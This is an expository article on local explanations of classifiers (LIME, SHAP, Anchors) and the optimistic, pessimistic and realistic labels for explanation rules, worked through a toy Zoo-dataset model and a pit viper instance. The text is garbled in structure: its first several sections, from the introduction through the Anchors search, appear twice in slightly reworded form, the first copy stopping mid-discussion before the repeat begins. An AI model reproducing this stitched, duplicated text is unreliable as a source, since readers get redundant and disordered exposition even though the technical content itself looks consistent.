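# Optimistic and pessimistic local explanations: when a rule fails to apply or contains irrelevant conditions

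## Local explanations as rules, and the example used throughout

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. Each input is a list of values for features such as age and income. A local explanation explains one prediction rather than the whole classifier, usually by naming a handful of features that mattered. People can read it as a rule that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values. The rule is optimistic if some input satisfies it but gets a different prediction, and pessimistic if it always holds but contains a condition that makes no difference. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) introduced these two labels in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* to test two popular explanation methods, LIME and Anchors.

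The instance is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values the classifier could receive, including combinations never recorded. It grows quickly with the number of features. Fifteen yes/no features allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations.

The complete account of a prediction is the classifier itself, but nobody can follow a neural network or several hundred decision trees step by step. Listing every feature with its influence doesn't help much either. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. They therefore wanted short explanations, and accepted that a short explanation can be faithful to the model only near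 the instance being explained. A feature that matters across the whole input space may not matter near that instance, and vice versa.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Ignatiev and colleagues use a toy model for the Zoo dataset, a public table of animals in seven classes. Each animal has 17 features: its name, its number of legs, and fifteen yes/no features such as whether it has hair or lays eggs. They trained the model with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees. Normally each class has many trees, and the model adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the largest total. In the toy model, each class has only one tree, and each tree tests a single condition.

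The scores below, rounded to four decimals, come from the figure in a 2020 overview by Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*. (The 2019 text gives 0.3615 for an animal that gives milk, apparently a misprint for 0.3115. No prediction depends on the difference, since either number beats every other score in the model.)

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
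| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | yes: −0.0547 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | no: −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | no: −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 | no: −0.0550 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | yes: −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 | no: −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | yes: 0.0290 |

The instance is a pit viper. The dataset records it as having no hair, feathers, milk, fins or legs. It lays eggs, has a backbone and a tail, breathes, hunts and is venomous. The dataset also lists it as not airborne, aquatic, toothed, domestic or cat-sized. The last column of the table shows its path through the seven trees. Six classes get a negative score and reptile gets 0.0290, so the model predicts reptile.

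Converting the seven scores to probabilities in the standard way (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the sum) gives reptile about 15% and every other class about 14%. This small margin doesn't matter here because the rules concern only which class comes first. It is important, however, that the model uses seven questions and ignores the other ten features, including hair and teeth.

### LIME and SHAP: a score for each feature

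LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the classifier as a black box that it can query but not open. It starts by redescribing the instance as a list of ones, each standing for something a person would recognise as present: a word in a text, a patch of an image, or, for a table row, a feature having the value it has in the instance. Then it makes perturbed copies by switching some of the ones to zero at random, and asks the classifier for its output on every copy. Copies that stay close to the instance get a large weight and distant ones a small weight, according to

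$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *x* is the instance, *z* the copy, *d* a measure of distance and σ a setting for how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME picks a limited number *K* of features and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the explanation. In an example of a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, sneezing and headache get positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue a negative one.

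The quality of a linear explanation depends on how close to linear the classifier is around the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though a poor fit on the perturbed copies gives some indication of this.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides up a single number: the gap between the model's average output and its output for the instance. Imagine revealing the features of the pit viper one at a time, and updating the expected output after each. The jump that occurs on revealing a feature is its contribution, but the jump depends on what one already knew, so SHAP averages over every order in which the features could come:

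$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The result is a Shapley value, a term from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. The scores φ and the average output sum exactly to the actual output.

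With 17 features there are 131,072 subsets, so in practice SHAP uses approximations. One of them is LIME's regression with a different weighting of the perturbed copies. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting makes the regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's own weighting, chosen by rule of thumb, does not.

Neither method outputs a rule, so a tester ranks the features by score, keeps the top few, and turns each into the condition that the feature has the value it has in the instance. If venom and feathers scored highest for the pit viper, the rule would be "venomous and no feathers, therefore reptile". The tester also has to decide how many features to keep. In the 2019 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues made this choice in a way that helped LIME. For each instance, they kept as many features as there were conditions in a rule they had already proved sufficient, and which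 would no longer be sufficient if any condition were dropped. Ignatiev later added SHAP to the comparison, but the overview doesn't describe how he turned its scores into a rule.

A defender of LIME or SHAP could fairly object to converting its scores into rules, because a score measures how far a feature moves the output, not whether the feature is enough to guarantee the prediction. In the Zoo model, suppose SHAP explains the reptile score alone, treats the features as independent, and half of all animals are venomous. The average reptile score is then about −0.008, and the pit viper's is 0.029. SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.037 to venom, because the reptile tree tests no other feature. This divides the credit correctly, but the rule "venomous, therefore reptile" fails for a venomous animal that gives milk, because its mammal score of 0.3115 far exceeds its reptile score of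 0.0290.

Still, people do apply these scores to new cases, and the inventors of LIME were among the first to worry about it. Their later paper on Anchors has an example of two film reviews, where the LIME explanation of one gives the word "not" a positive influence because it appeared in the phrase "not bad". A reader who assumed "not" had the same influence in the other review would be wrong, and a list of coefficients doesn't show where it stops applying.

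### Anchors: a search for a short rule

As a remedy, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed in *Anchors* to output a rule from the start. An anchor is a set of conditions that the instance meets and that is enough, with high probability, for the prediction. An example is "If the review contains both *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive." When a case doesn't meet the conditions, the user knows that the explanation doesn't apply to it.

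Two quantities govern the search. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the instance, and *A* a rule, with *A*(*z*) = 1 if input *z* satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be a perturbation distribution, that is, a recipe for generating variations on the instance at random. Then

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big].$$

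Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the instance. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Both shares are measured under *D*, so they mean little without knowing what *D* is. If each yes/no feature were set by a fair coin toss under *D*, a rule with four such conditions would have a coverage of 1/16, and each extra condition would halve it. If inputs were instead drawn from recorded animals, the rule's coverage would be the fraction of those animals that satisfy it.

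A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. High precision alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that copies every feature value of the instance has a precision of 1 but applies to almost no other instance. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the threshold. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that looked for the shortest rule instead, on the grounds that length roughly measures the effort of using a rule and that longer rules cover less. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the default code for text still looks for the shortest rule.

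The search begins with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and tries adding each possible condition in turn. For each candidate it draws inputs from *D* that satisfy the candidate, runs the classifier on them, and counts how often the prediction matches. It spends most of its draws on the candidates that are hard to tell apart, keeps the ten best, and extends those by another condition. It accepts a rule once a lower confidence bound on the precision rises above τ. Formally, the requirement is

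$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with δ = 0.05 in the paper's experiments.

Anchors estimates precision from samples, and its rules can have exceptions for several reasons. Even if the estimate were perfect, a threshold of 0.95 would let one matching input in twenty get a different prediction. The estimate may also be too high. *D* itself is another source of exceptions, and I think it is the most important one for what follows, because more sampling can't correct it.

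## Local explanations as rules, and the example used throughout

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, or patients into those with flu and those without. Each input is a list of features, such as age, income or temperature, and each feature has a value. A local explanation explains one prediction rather than the whole classifier, usually by naming a handful of features that mattered. People can read it as a rule that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values. The rule is optimistic if some input meets its conditions but gets a different prediction, and pessimistic if it always holds but contains a condition that makes no difference. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) introduced these two labels to test two popular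 explanation methods, LIME and Anchors.

The instance is the input whose prediction someone wants explained. The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values the classifier could receive, including combinations nobody has recorded. Even fifteen yes/no features allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations.

The classifier itself is the complete account of a prediction, but nobody can follow a neural network or several hundred decision trees step by step. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand why the model made it, even if they can see every feature's weight. They therefore asked for short explanations, and accepted that these may be faithful to the model only near the instance being explained. A feature that matters a great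 deal across the whole input space may not matter there, and vice versa.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their argument with a toy model for the Zoo dataset, a public table of animals in seven classes. Each animal has 17 features: its name, its number of legs, and fifteen yes/no features such as whether it has hair or lays eggs. They trained the model with XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees that each produce a score. The model adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the largest total. Normally each class has many trees, but in the toy model each class has only one, and each tree tests a single condition.

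The scores below, rounded to four decimals, come from the figure in a 2020 overview by Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*. (The 2019 text gives 0.3615 for an animal that gives milk, apparently a misprint for 0.3115. No prediction depends on the difference, since either number beats every other score in the model.)

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
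| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | yes: −0.0547 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | no: −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | no: −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0550 | no: −0.0550 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | yes: −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3115 | −0.0537 | no: −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | yes: 0.0290 |

The instance is a pit viper. It has no hair, feathers, milk, fins or legs. It lays eggs, has a backbone and a tail, breathes, hunts and is venomous. It is not airborne, aquatic, domestic or cat-sized, and the dataset records it as not toothed. The last column of the table shows its result in each of the seven trees. Six classes get negative scores and reptile gets 0.0290, so the model predicts reptile.

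Reptile wins narrowly, with a probability of about 15% against about 14% for every other class, when the seven scores are turned into probabilities in the standard way (raise *e* to each score, then divide by the sum). The margin can be ignored, because a rule of this kind concerns only which class comes first. Ten of the features, including hair and teeth, have no influence through the model's seven questions.

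### LIME and SHAP: a score for each feature

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the classifier as a black box that it can query but not open. It starts by redescribing the instance as a list of ones, each standing for something a person would recognise as present: a word in a text, a patch of an image, or, for a table row, a feature having the value it has in the instance. Then it makes perturbed copies by switching some of the ones to zero at random, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies close to the instance get a large weight and distant ones a small weight, according to

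$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *x* is the instance, *z* the copy, *d* a measure of distance and σ a setting for how fast the weight falls off. Finally LIME picks a limited number *K* of features and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the explanation. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, sneezing and headache might get positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue a negative one.

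The quality of a linear explanation depends on how close to linear the classifier is around the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though a poor fit on the perturbed copies is some warning of this.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides up a single number: the gap between the model's average output and its output for the instance. Imagine revealing the features of the pit viper one at a time, and updating the expected output after each. The jump on revealing a feature is its contribution, but the jump depends on what one already knew, so SHAP averages over every order in which the features could come:

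$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already revealed, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*. The result is a Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. The scores φ and the average output sum to the actual output.

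With 17 features there are 131,072 subsets, so SHAP often relies on approximations. One of them is LIME's regression with a different weighting of the perturbed copies. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting makes the regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's rule-of-thumb weighting doesn't.

Neither method outputs a rule. To get one, a tester ranks the features by score, keeps the top few, and turns each into the condition that the feature has the value it has in the instance. If venom and feathers ranked highest for the pit viper, the rule would be "venomous and no feathers, therefore reptile". The tester must also choose how many features to keep. In the 2019 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues helped LIME somewhat by keeping, for each instance, as many features as there were conditions in a rule they had already proved to be sufficient and to have no condition that could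 be dropped. Ignatiev later added SHAP to the comparison but did not describe how he turned its scores into a rule.

A defender of LIME or SHAP could fairly object to converting their scores into rules, because a score measures how far a feature moves the output, not whether the feature is enough to guarantee the prediction. Suppose SHAP explains only the Zoo model's reptile score and treats the features as independent, and suppose half of all animals are venomous. The average reptile score is then about −0.008, and the pit viper's is 0.029. SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.037 to venom, because the reptile tree tests no other feature. This is exactly right as a division of credit, but the rule "if venomous, then reptile" fails for any venomous animal that gives milk, because its mammal score of 0.3115 exceeds its reptile score of 0.0290.

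Still, people are liable to apply these scores to new cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, raised this concern in *Anchors* (2018) with an example of two sentences given to a sentiment classifier. In LIME's explanation of the first, the word "not" has a positive influence because it appears in the phrase "not bad". A reader who assumed the same of the second sentence would be wrong, and a list of coefficients doesn't show where it stops applying.

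### Anchors: a search for a short rule

Their remedy was to output a rule from the start. An anchor is a set of conditions that the instance meets and that is enough, with high probability, for the prediction. An example is "If the review contains both *not* and *bad*, the model predicts positive." When a new case doesn't meet the conditions, the user knows the explanation doesn't apply to it.

Two quantities govern the search. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the instance, and *A* a rule, with *A*(*z*) = 1 if input *z* satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be a perturbation distribution, that is, a recipe for generating variations on the instance at random. Then

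$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\big[A(z)\big].$$

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the instance. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Both depend on the distribution *D* and are hard to interpret without knowing *D*. If *D* set each yes/no feature by a fair coin toss, a rule with four such conditions would have a coverage of 1/16, and each extra condition would halve it. If *D* instead draws from recorded animals, the rule's coverage is the fraction of those animals that satisfy it.

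A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. A rule that copies every feature value of the instance has a precision of 1 but applies to almost nothing else, so Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the threshold. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest rule instead, on the grounds that length is a reasonable proxy for effort and that longer rules cover less. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), the default code for text still does this.

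The search begins with the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and tries adding each possible condition in turn. For each candidate it draws inputs from *D* that satisfy the candidate, runs the classifier on them, and counts how often the prediction matches. It concentrates its draws on the candidates that are hard to tell apart, keeps the ten best, and extends those by another condition. It accepts a rule once a lower confidence bound on the precision rises above τ. Formally, the requirement is

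$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with δ = 0.05 in the paper's experiments.

The 0.95 is therefore a threshold for an estimate from samples. Even if the estimate were exact, up to one in twenty inputs that satisfy the rule could get a different prediction, and the estimate has some chance of being too high. More samples can reduce that chance, but the precision still depends on the choice of *D*. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values that the rule fixes and take all the other values from a single record in a validation dataset. If no record combines two particular values outside the rule, the sampling will never try them together. For text, Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code replaces words with a placeholder, while the paper describes replacing them with similar words, so the same rule can have two different precisions.

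Anchors can still be useful to people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations to 26 students with some machine-learning training and asked them to predict the model's behaviour on new cases or answer "I don't know". On census data about income, after one explanation, students given an anchor were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68.3% of the time for LIME. They also made predictions in far fewer cases (43.1% against 89.2%), which is arguably the intended effect. On data about reoffending, students' predictions after one explanation were right about 98% of the time with either method. The study was small, but 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

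### The rule for the pit viper

Given the toy Zoo model and the pit viper, Anchors produced this rule: if the animal has no hair, gives no milk, is not toothed and has no fins, then it is a reptile. Ignatiev and colleagues report no estimated precision for it. The rule is short and easy to apply, and the pit viper satisfies it. But it looks odd beside the table of scores, because two of its four conditions concern features that appear in none of the seven trees. It also leaves out feathers, legs, backbone, tail and venom, even though venom is the only feature in the reptile tree.

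Earlier evaluations gave little evidence on whether that matters. The 2018 paper compared Anchors with LIME, using held-out records and human users, and Anchors came out well ahead on precision. As far as Ignatiev and colleagues knew, nobody had compared either method with a standard that covers every possible input. They could do so because they wrote the model's trees as a logical formula instead of treating the model as a black box, and a formula allows proofs about inputs that no one has sampled. The pit viper's rule didn't require such a proof, since a toad in the same dataset was a counterexample. But they wanted to know whether explanations in general hold over the whole input space, and sampling alone can't establish that.

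## What it means for a rule to be optimistic or pessimistic

Both labels rest on a single idea, sufficiency, which is a claim about every possible input.

### Sufficiency and the three labels

As before, *f* is the classifier and *x* the instance. A rule selects a set *S* of features and requires each of them to have the value it has in the instance. The rule is sufficient if

$$\forall z:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big] \rightarrow f(z) = f(x),$$

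where ⋀ means that all the conditions hold together. In words, any input *z* that matches the instance on the features in *S* gets the same prediction, whatever its other values are. Apart from the symbols, this is the definition that Marques-Silva (2023) gives in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*.

A useful rule includes some of the instance's values but not all of them. A rule that includes every value is always sufficient, while the empty rule is sufficient only if the classifier gives every input the same prediction.

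A rule is optimistic if it is not sufficient, meaning that its conditions do not guarantee the prediction. It is pessimistic if it is sufficient but would remain so without one or more of its conditions. It is realistic if it is sufficient and needs every condition to be so. These labels have no degrees, so a single exception among a million inputs makes a rule optimistic, and a single unnecessary condition makes a sufficient rule pessimistic.

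Two phrases in the 2019 paper can be misread. Ignatiev and colleagues say that an optimistic explanation "fails to apply" to some input. They mean that the input meets the rule's conditions but gets a different prediction, not that it fails to meet them. They also call sufficient rules "global explanations", a term that elsewhere usually means explanations of a whole model. Each of their global explanations still explains one prediction, and is global only because it holds across the whole input space.

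The names changed within a year. Ignatiev's 2020 overview uses plainer names for the same three categories, and most later papers use the vocabulary of abductive explanations.

| 2019 label | Definition | 2020 label | As an abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Not sufficient | Incorrect | Not one, even in the weak sense |
| Pessimistic | Sufficient, not minimal | Redundant | Weak |
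| Realistic | Sufficient and minimal | Correct | Full |

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values. An abductive explanation is also called a "prime implicant explanation" or a "sufficient reason". An implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees some statement, and it is prime if removing any condition breaks the guarantee.

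The newer words also have problems. A "redundant" rule in the 2020 scheme is correct in the ordinary sense, because it never fails. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) avoids this confusion by describing abductive explanations as "both correct and irredundant". Marques-Silva uses "weak" inconsistently, first only for sets of features that are sufficient but not minimal, then in his formulas for every sufficient set, minimal or not.

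### Why it is enough to drop one condition at a time

A sufficient rule stays sufficient when conditions are added to it. Suppose *S* is sufficient and *T* contains *S* plus other features. Any input that matches the instance on *T* also matches it on *S*, so it gets the same prediction. Therefore *T* is also sufficient. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Monotonicity greatly reduces the number of checks needed to test whether a rule is minimal. A rule is minimal if no smaller selection of its conditions is sufficient, and a rule with *k* conditions has 2*ᵏ* − 1 smaller selections. But a tester only has to try the *k* selections that leave out a single condition. Any smaller selection *S*′ lacks at least one condition, say *j*, so it lies inside the selection that leaves out only *j*. If *S*′ were sufficient, that selection would be too, by monotonicity. So if all *k* selections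 fail, no smaller selection is sufficient. For a rule with six conditions this means 6 checks instead of 63, and for one with all 17 Zoo features it means 17 instead of 131,071.

Adding a condition can, however, lower precision, the quantity that Anchors estimates. A small classifier from *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows this. It has four yes/no features and predicts 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or features 1 and 4, or features 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the prediction is 0. Of the 16 possible inputs, 8 get a 0, which gives the empty rule a precision of 50% if all inputs are equally likely. Adding the condition that feature 2 is 1, as it is in the instance, leaves 8 inputs, of which only 3 get a 0, so precision falls to 37.5%. If a rule only has to be right 95% of the time, dropping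 one condition might therefore take it below the threshold and dropping two might bring it back above, so testing single deletions can't establish that the rule is minimal.

### The two minimal rules for the pit viper

The Zoo model is small enough to find every minimal sufficient rule by hand. A reptile prediction requires no feathers, no milk, no fins, a backbone and a number of legs other than six. The table of scores shows that if any of these conditions fails, another class scores higher than reptile, even when the animal is venomous. When all five hold, the five classes other than reptile and amphibian score −0.0537 or less and can't be predicted. Amphibian is the only remaining alternative, and its score depends on whether the animal has a tail.

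| Tail | Venomous | Amphibian | Reptile | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −0.0547 | 0.0290 | Reptile |
| Yes | No | −0.0547 | −0.0445 | Reptile |
| No | Yes | 0.0079 | 0.0290 | Reptile |
| No | No | 0.0079 | −0.0445 | Amphibian |

So the model predicts reptile exactly when the five conditions hold and the animal has a tail or venom. The toad has neither, which is why it comes out as an amphibian. The pit viper has both, and this gives it exactly two minimal sufficient rules:

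- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, tail;
- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, venomous.

Ignatiev and colleagues print the rule that includes the tail, with "legs = 0" in place of "not six legs". The rule leaves out venom, even though SHAP would give venom all the credit for the reptile score. The model classifies an animal with a tail as a reptile even without venom, because the reptile score is then −0.0445, the highest of seven negative scores.

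Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it is in every minimal rule for the instance, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. Of the 17 features for the pit viper, feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs are necessary. Tail and venom are relevant but not necessary, since each matters only when the rule lacks the other. The remaining ten features, including hair and teeth, are irrelevant.

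A rule with all seven features that the model uses is sufficient but pessimistic, because someone could drop either the tail or the venom from it, but not both. A tester who has dropped one condition therefore has to check the others against the shortened rule. Other instances have no necessary features. Another classifier in the same paper predicts 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1. When all three are 1, any two of them make a minimal rule, so no feature is in all three rules.

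A feature is necessary if changing it while keeping all the others fixed can change the prediction. Otherwise, the other features are sufficient on their own, and some subset of them forms a minimal rule. A pit viper with feathers would be classified as a bird, so the feathers feature is necessary. Removing only its tail, or only its venom, leaves it classified as a reptile.

But that test doesn't distinguish the tail from hair, because changing the pit viper's hair has no effect either. To discover that the tail is relevant, one has to find a case where it makes a difference, namely an animal without venom. In general this is much harder. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, Huang and colleagues proved that necessity can be tested efficiently but that deciding relevance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Capdevielle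 and Cifuentes (2025) showed in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that necessity is easy to detect even in neural networks.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) calls an irrelevant feature "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". This is fair as a claim about one prediction, since no minimal rule for that prediction uses the feature, but the model may still use it. In the Zoo model, the score for milk is higher than any score another class can get, so a bear has only one minimal rule, whose only condition is that the animal gives milk. Feathers, fins, backbone, legs, tail and venom are irrelevant to the bear's prediction, although the model has a tree for each of them. No tree uses hair or teeth, so they are irrelevant to every prediction the model makes.

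### One label for a rule with two faults

The Anchors rule for the pit viper (no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins) has only two of the six conditions in either minimal rule, so it is optimistic. It also includes two irrelevant conditions, those on hair and teeth.

The 2019 scheme records only the first of these faults, because it applies its tests in a fixed order. Ignatiev and colleagues first check whether the rule is sufficient. If it isn't, they label it optimistic and try to repair it. If it is, they try to drop conditions, and label the rule pessimistic if they succeed and realistic if they don't. The Anchors rule isn't sufficient, so they label it optimistic and don't test whether it has conditions that could be dropped.

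In a table of results, the share of pessimistic rules includes only rules that never fail and have irrelevant conditions. If nearly all the rules for a dataset are optimistic, the pessimistic share must be tiny, however many irrelevant conditions the rules contain. A method could even lower its pessimistic share by making its rules with irrelevant conditions fail.

One reason to keep the labels separate is that "irrelevant" is harder to define for a rule that fails. The pit viper's case is clear. Dropping hair and teeth leaves the rule "no milk and no fins", which covers four times as many inputs. The model doesn't use hair or teeth, so exactly the same proportion of matching inputs are reptiles (counting all inputs equally). But in the four-feature classifier above, adding feature 2 to the empty rule lowered the precision from 50% to 37.5%, even though the feature is in no minimal rule for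 the instance. Whether it counts as irrelevant or harmful depends on which of these two reasonable tests is used. The 2019 scheme doesn't require a choice between them, but it also doesn't count irrelevant conditions in a rule that fails.

### Minimal does not mean smallest

No condition can be dropped from a minimal rule, but a different choice of features might still give a shorter rule. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants who own a house or who have a steady job, no debts and ten years at the same address. One applicant meets all four conditions. "Owns a house" is a minimal sufficient rule. So is "steady job, no debts, ten years at the same address", because if any of the three is missing, the model refuses applicants without a house. Both rules are realistic, but only "owns a house" is a smallest sufficient rule, because it has one condition instead of three.

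The pit viper example doesn't show this difference in length, since both of its minimal rules have six conditions, but the difference is sometimes large on real data. Ignatiev and colleagues started from the Anchors rule for each instance and computed both a minimal rule and a smallest one. On the German credit data, which have 21 features, the minimal rules had 9.0 conditions on average and the smallest ones 6.3. For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the averages were 4.4 and 3.6. For the Lending Club loans, they were both 1.4. A rule for a German borrower could therefore be labelled "realistic" and still have about 40% more conditions than it needed.

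The labels require only that a rule be minimal, largely for a practical reason. Deleting features one at a time can show that a rule is minimal, but not that no other selection of features is shorter. Finding a smallest rule is much harder computationally for most kinds of model. Linear models are an exception because each feature that a rule fixes contributes separately to keeping the score on the right side of the boundary. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves that taking the features with the largest contributions until the total is enough gives a smallest rule. No smaller selection could work, because the largest contributions give the highest possible total for any number of features.

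### Conditions that are necessary but too narrow

Even a smallest rule can exclude inputs unnecessarily. So far, every condition has fixed a feature at one exact value. If a model treats everyone aged 6 to 30 alike, the condition "age is 25" may be impossible to drop and still be far narrower than necessary.

The published rule for the pit viper has this fault. It includes "legs = 0", but the only question the model asks about legs is whether there are six. A lizard with four legs, a backbone and a tail, and without feathers, milk or fins, is a reptile in this model for the same reasons as the pit viper, yet the rule doesn't cover it. Under the 2019 definitions the rule is nevertheless realistic, since without any condition on legs it would fail for a six-legged animal. (It also matters how one counts conditions. The developers of PyXAI, a library of explanation tools, and their critics later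 disagreed about what counts as one.)

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2024), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, let each condition allow a set of values instead of one. If *Eᵢ* is the set allowed for feature *i*, it must include the instance's own value, and the rule is sufficient if

$$\forall z:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i \in E_i\Big] \rightarrow f(z) = f(x).$$

An inflated explanation is built from a minimal rule by enlarging each set of allowed values, *Eᵢ*, until adding any other value would make the rule fail. If *Eᵢ* contains only the instance's value, the condition is an ordinary equality. If it contains every possible value, the condition excludes nothing, so dropping a condition is the extreme case of widening it. Pessimistic rules and over-narrow rules are therefore both more restrictive than necessary, to different degrees.

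The main example is a model that grades students. The score is the higher of a weighted mark (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework) and the mark for an optional project. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and a score from 7 to below 9 earns a B. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project. The weighted mark and the project mark are both 8, so the grade is a B. A minimal rule for this grade is "quiz = 5 and project = 8".

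Widening the conditions shows that a mediocre quiz mark is part of the reason for a good grade only because a better mark could have earned an A. With the project at 8, the student can't fall below a B, so the quiz mark could be as low as 0. Full marks for the exam and homework would contribute 7 points, and a quiz mark of 6⅔ or more could then lift the total to 9, enough for an A. Izza and colleagues raise the quiz mark 0.2 at a time, so they stop at 6.6. Widening the project condition in the same way gives the new rule "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8".

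The gains in coverage in the experiments on 35 datasets are hard to interpret. On average, the widened rules covered about 5 times as much of the input space as the original ones for data on reoffending, and about 5 × 10³⁸ times as much for the texture dataset, which has 40 numerical features. Such a large gain mostly reflects how little the original rules covered, because they fixed about 23 features at exact values, and each fixed value excludes almost all of that feature's range.

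Widening a rule's ranges too far, however, makes the rule optimistic. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) gives an example from Anchors, a method that already produces ranges. The rule classifies an iris as versicolor if its sepals are at most 3.0 wide and its petals more than 1.5 long. It covers many flowers, but nothing guarantees that its ranges aren't too wide.

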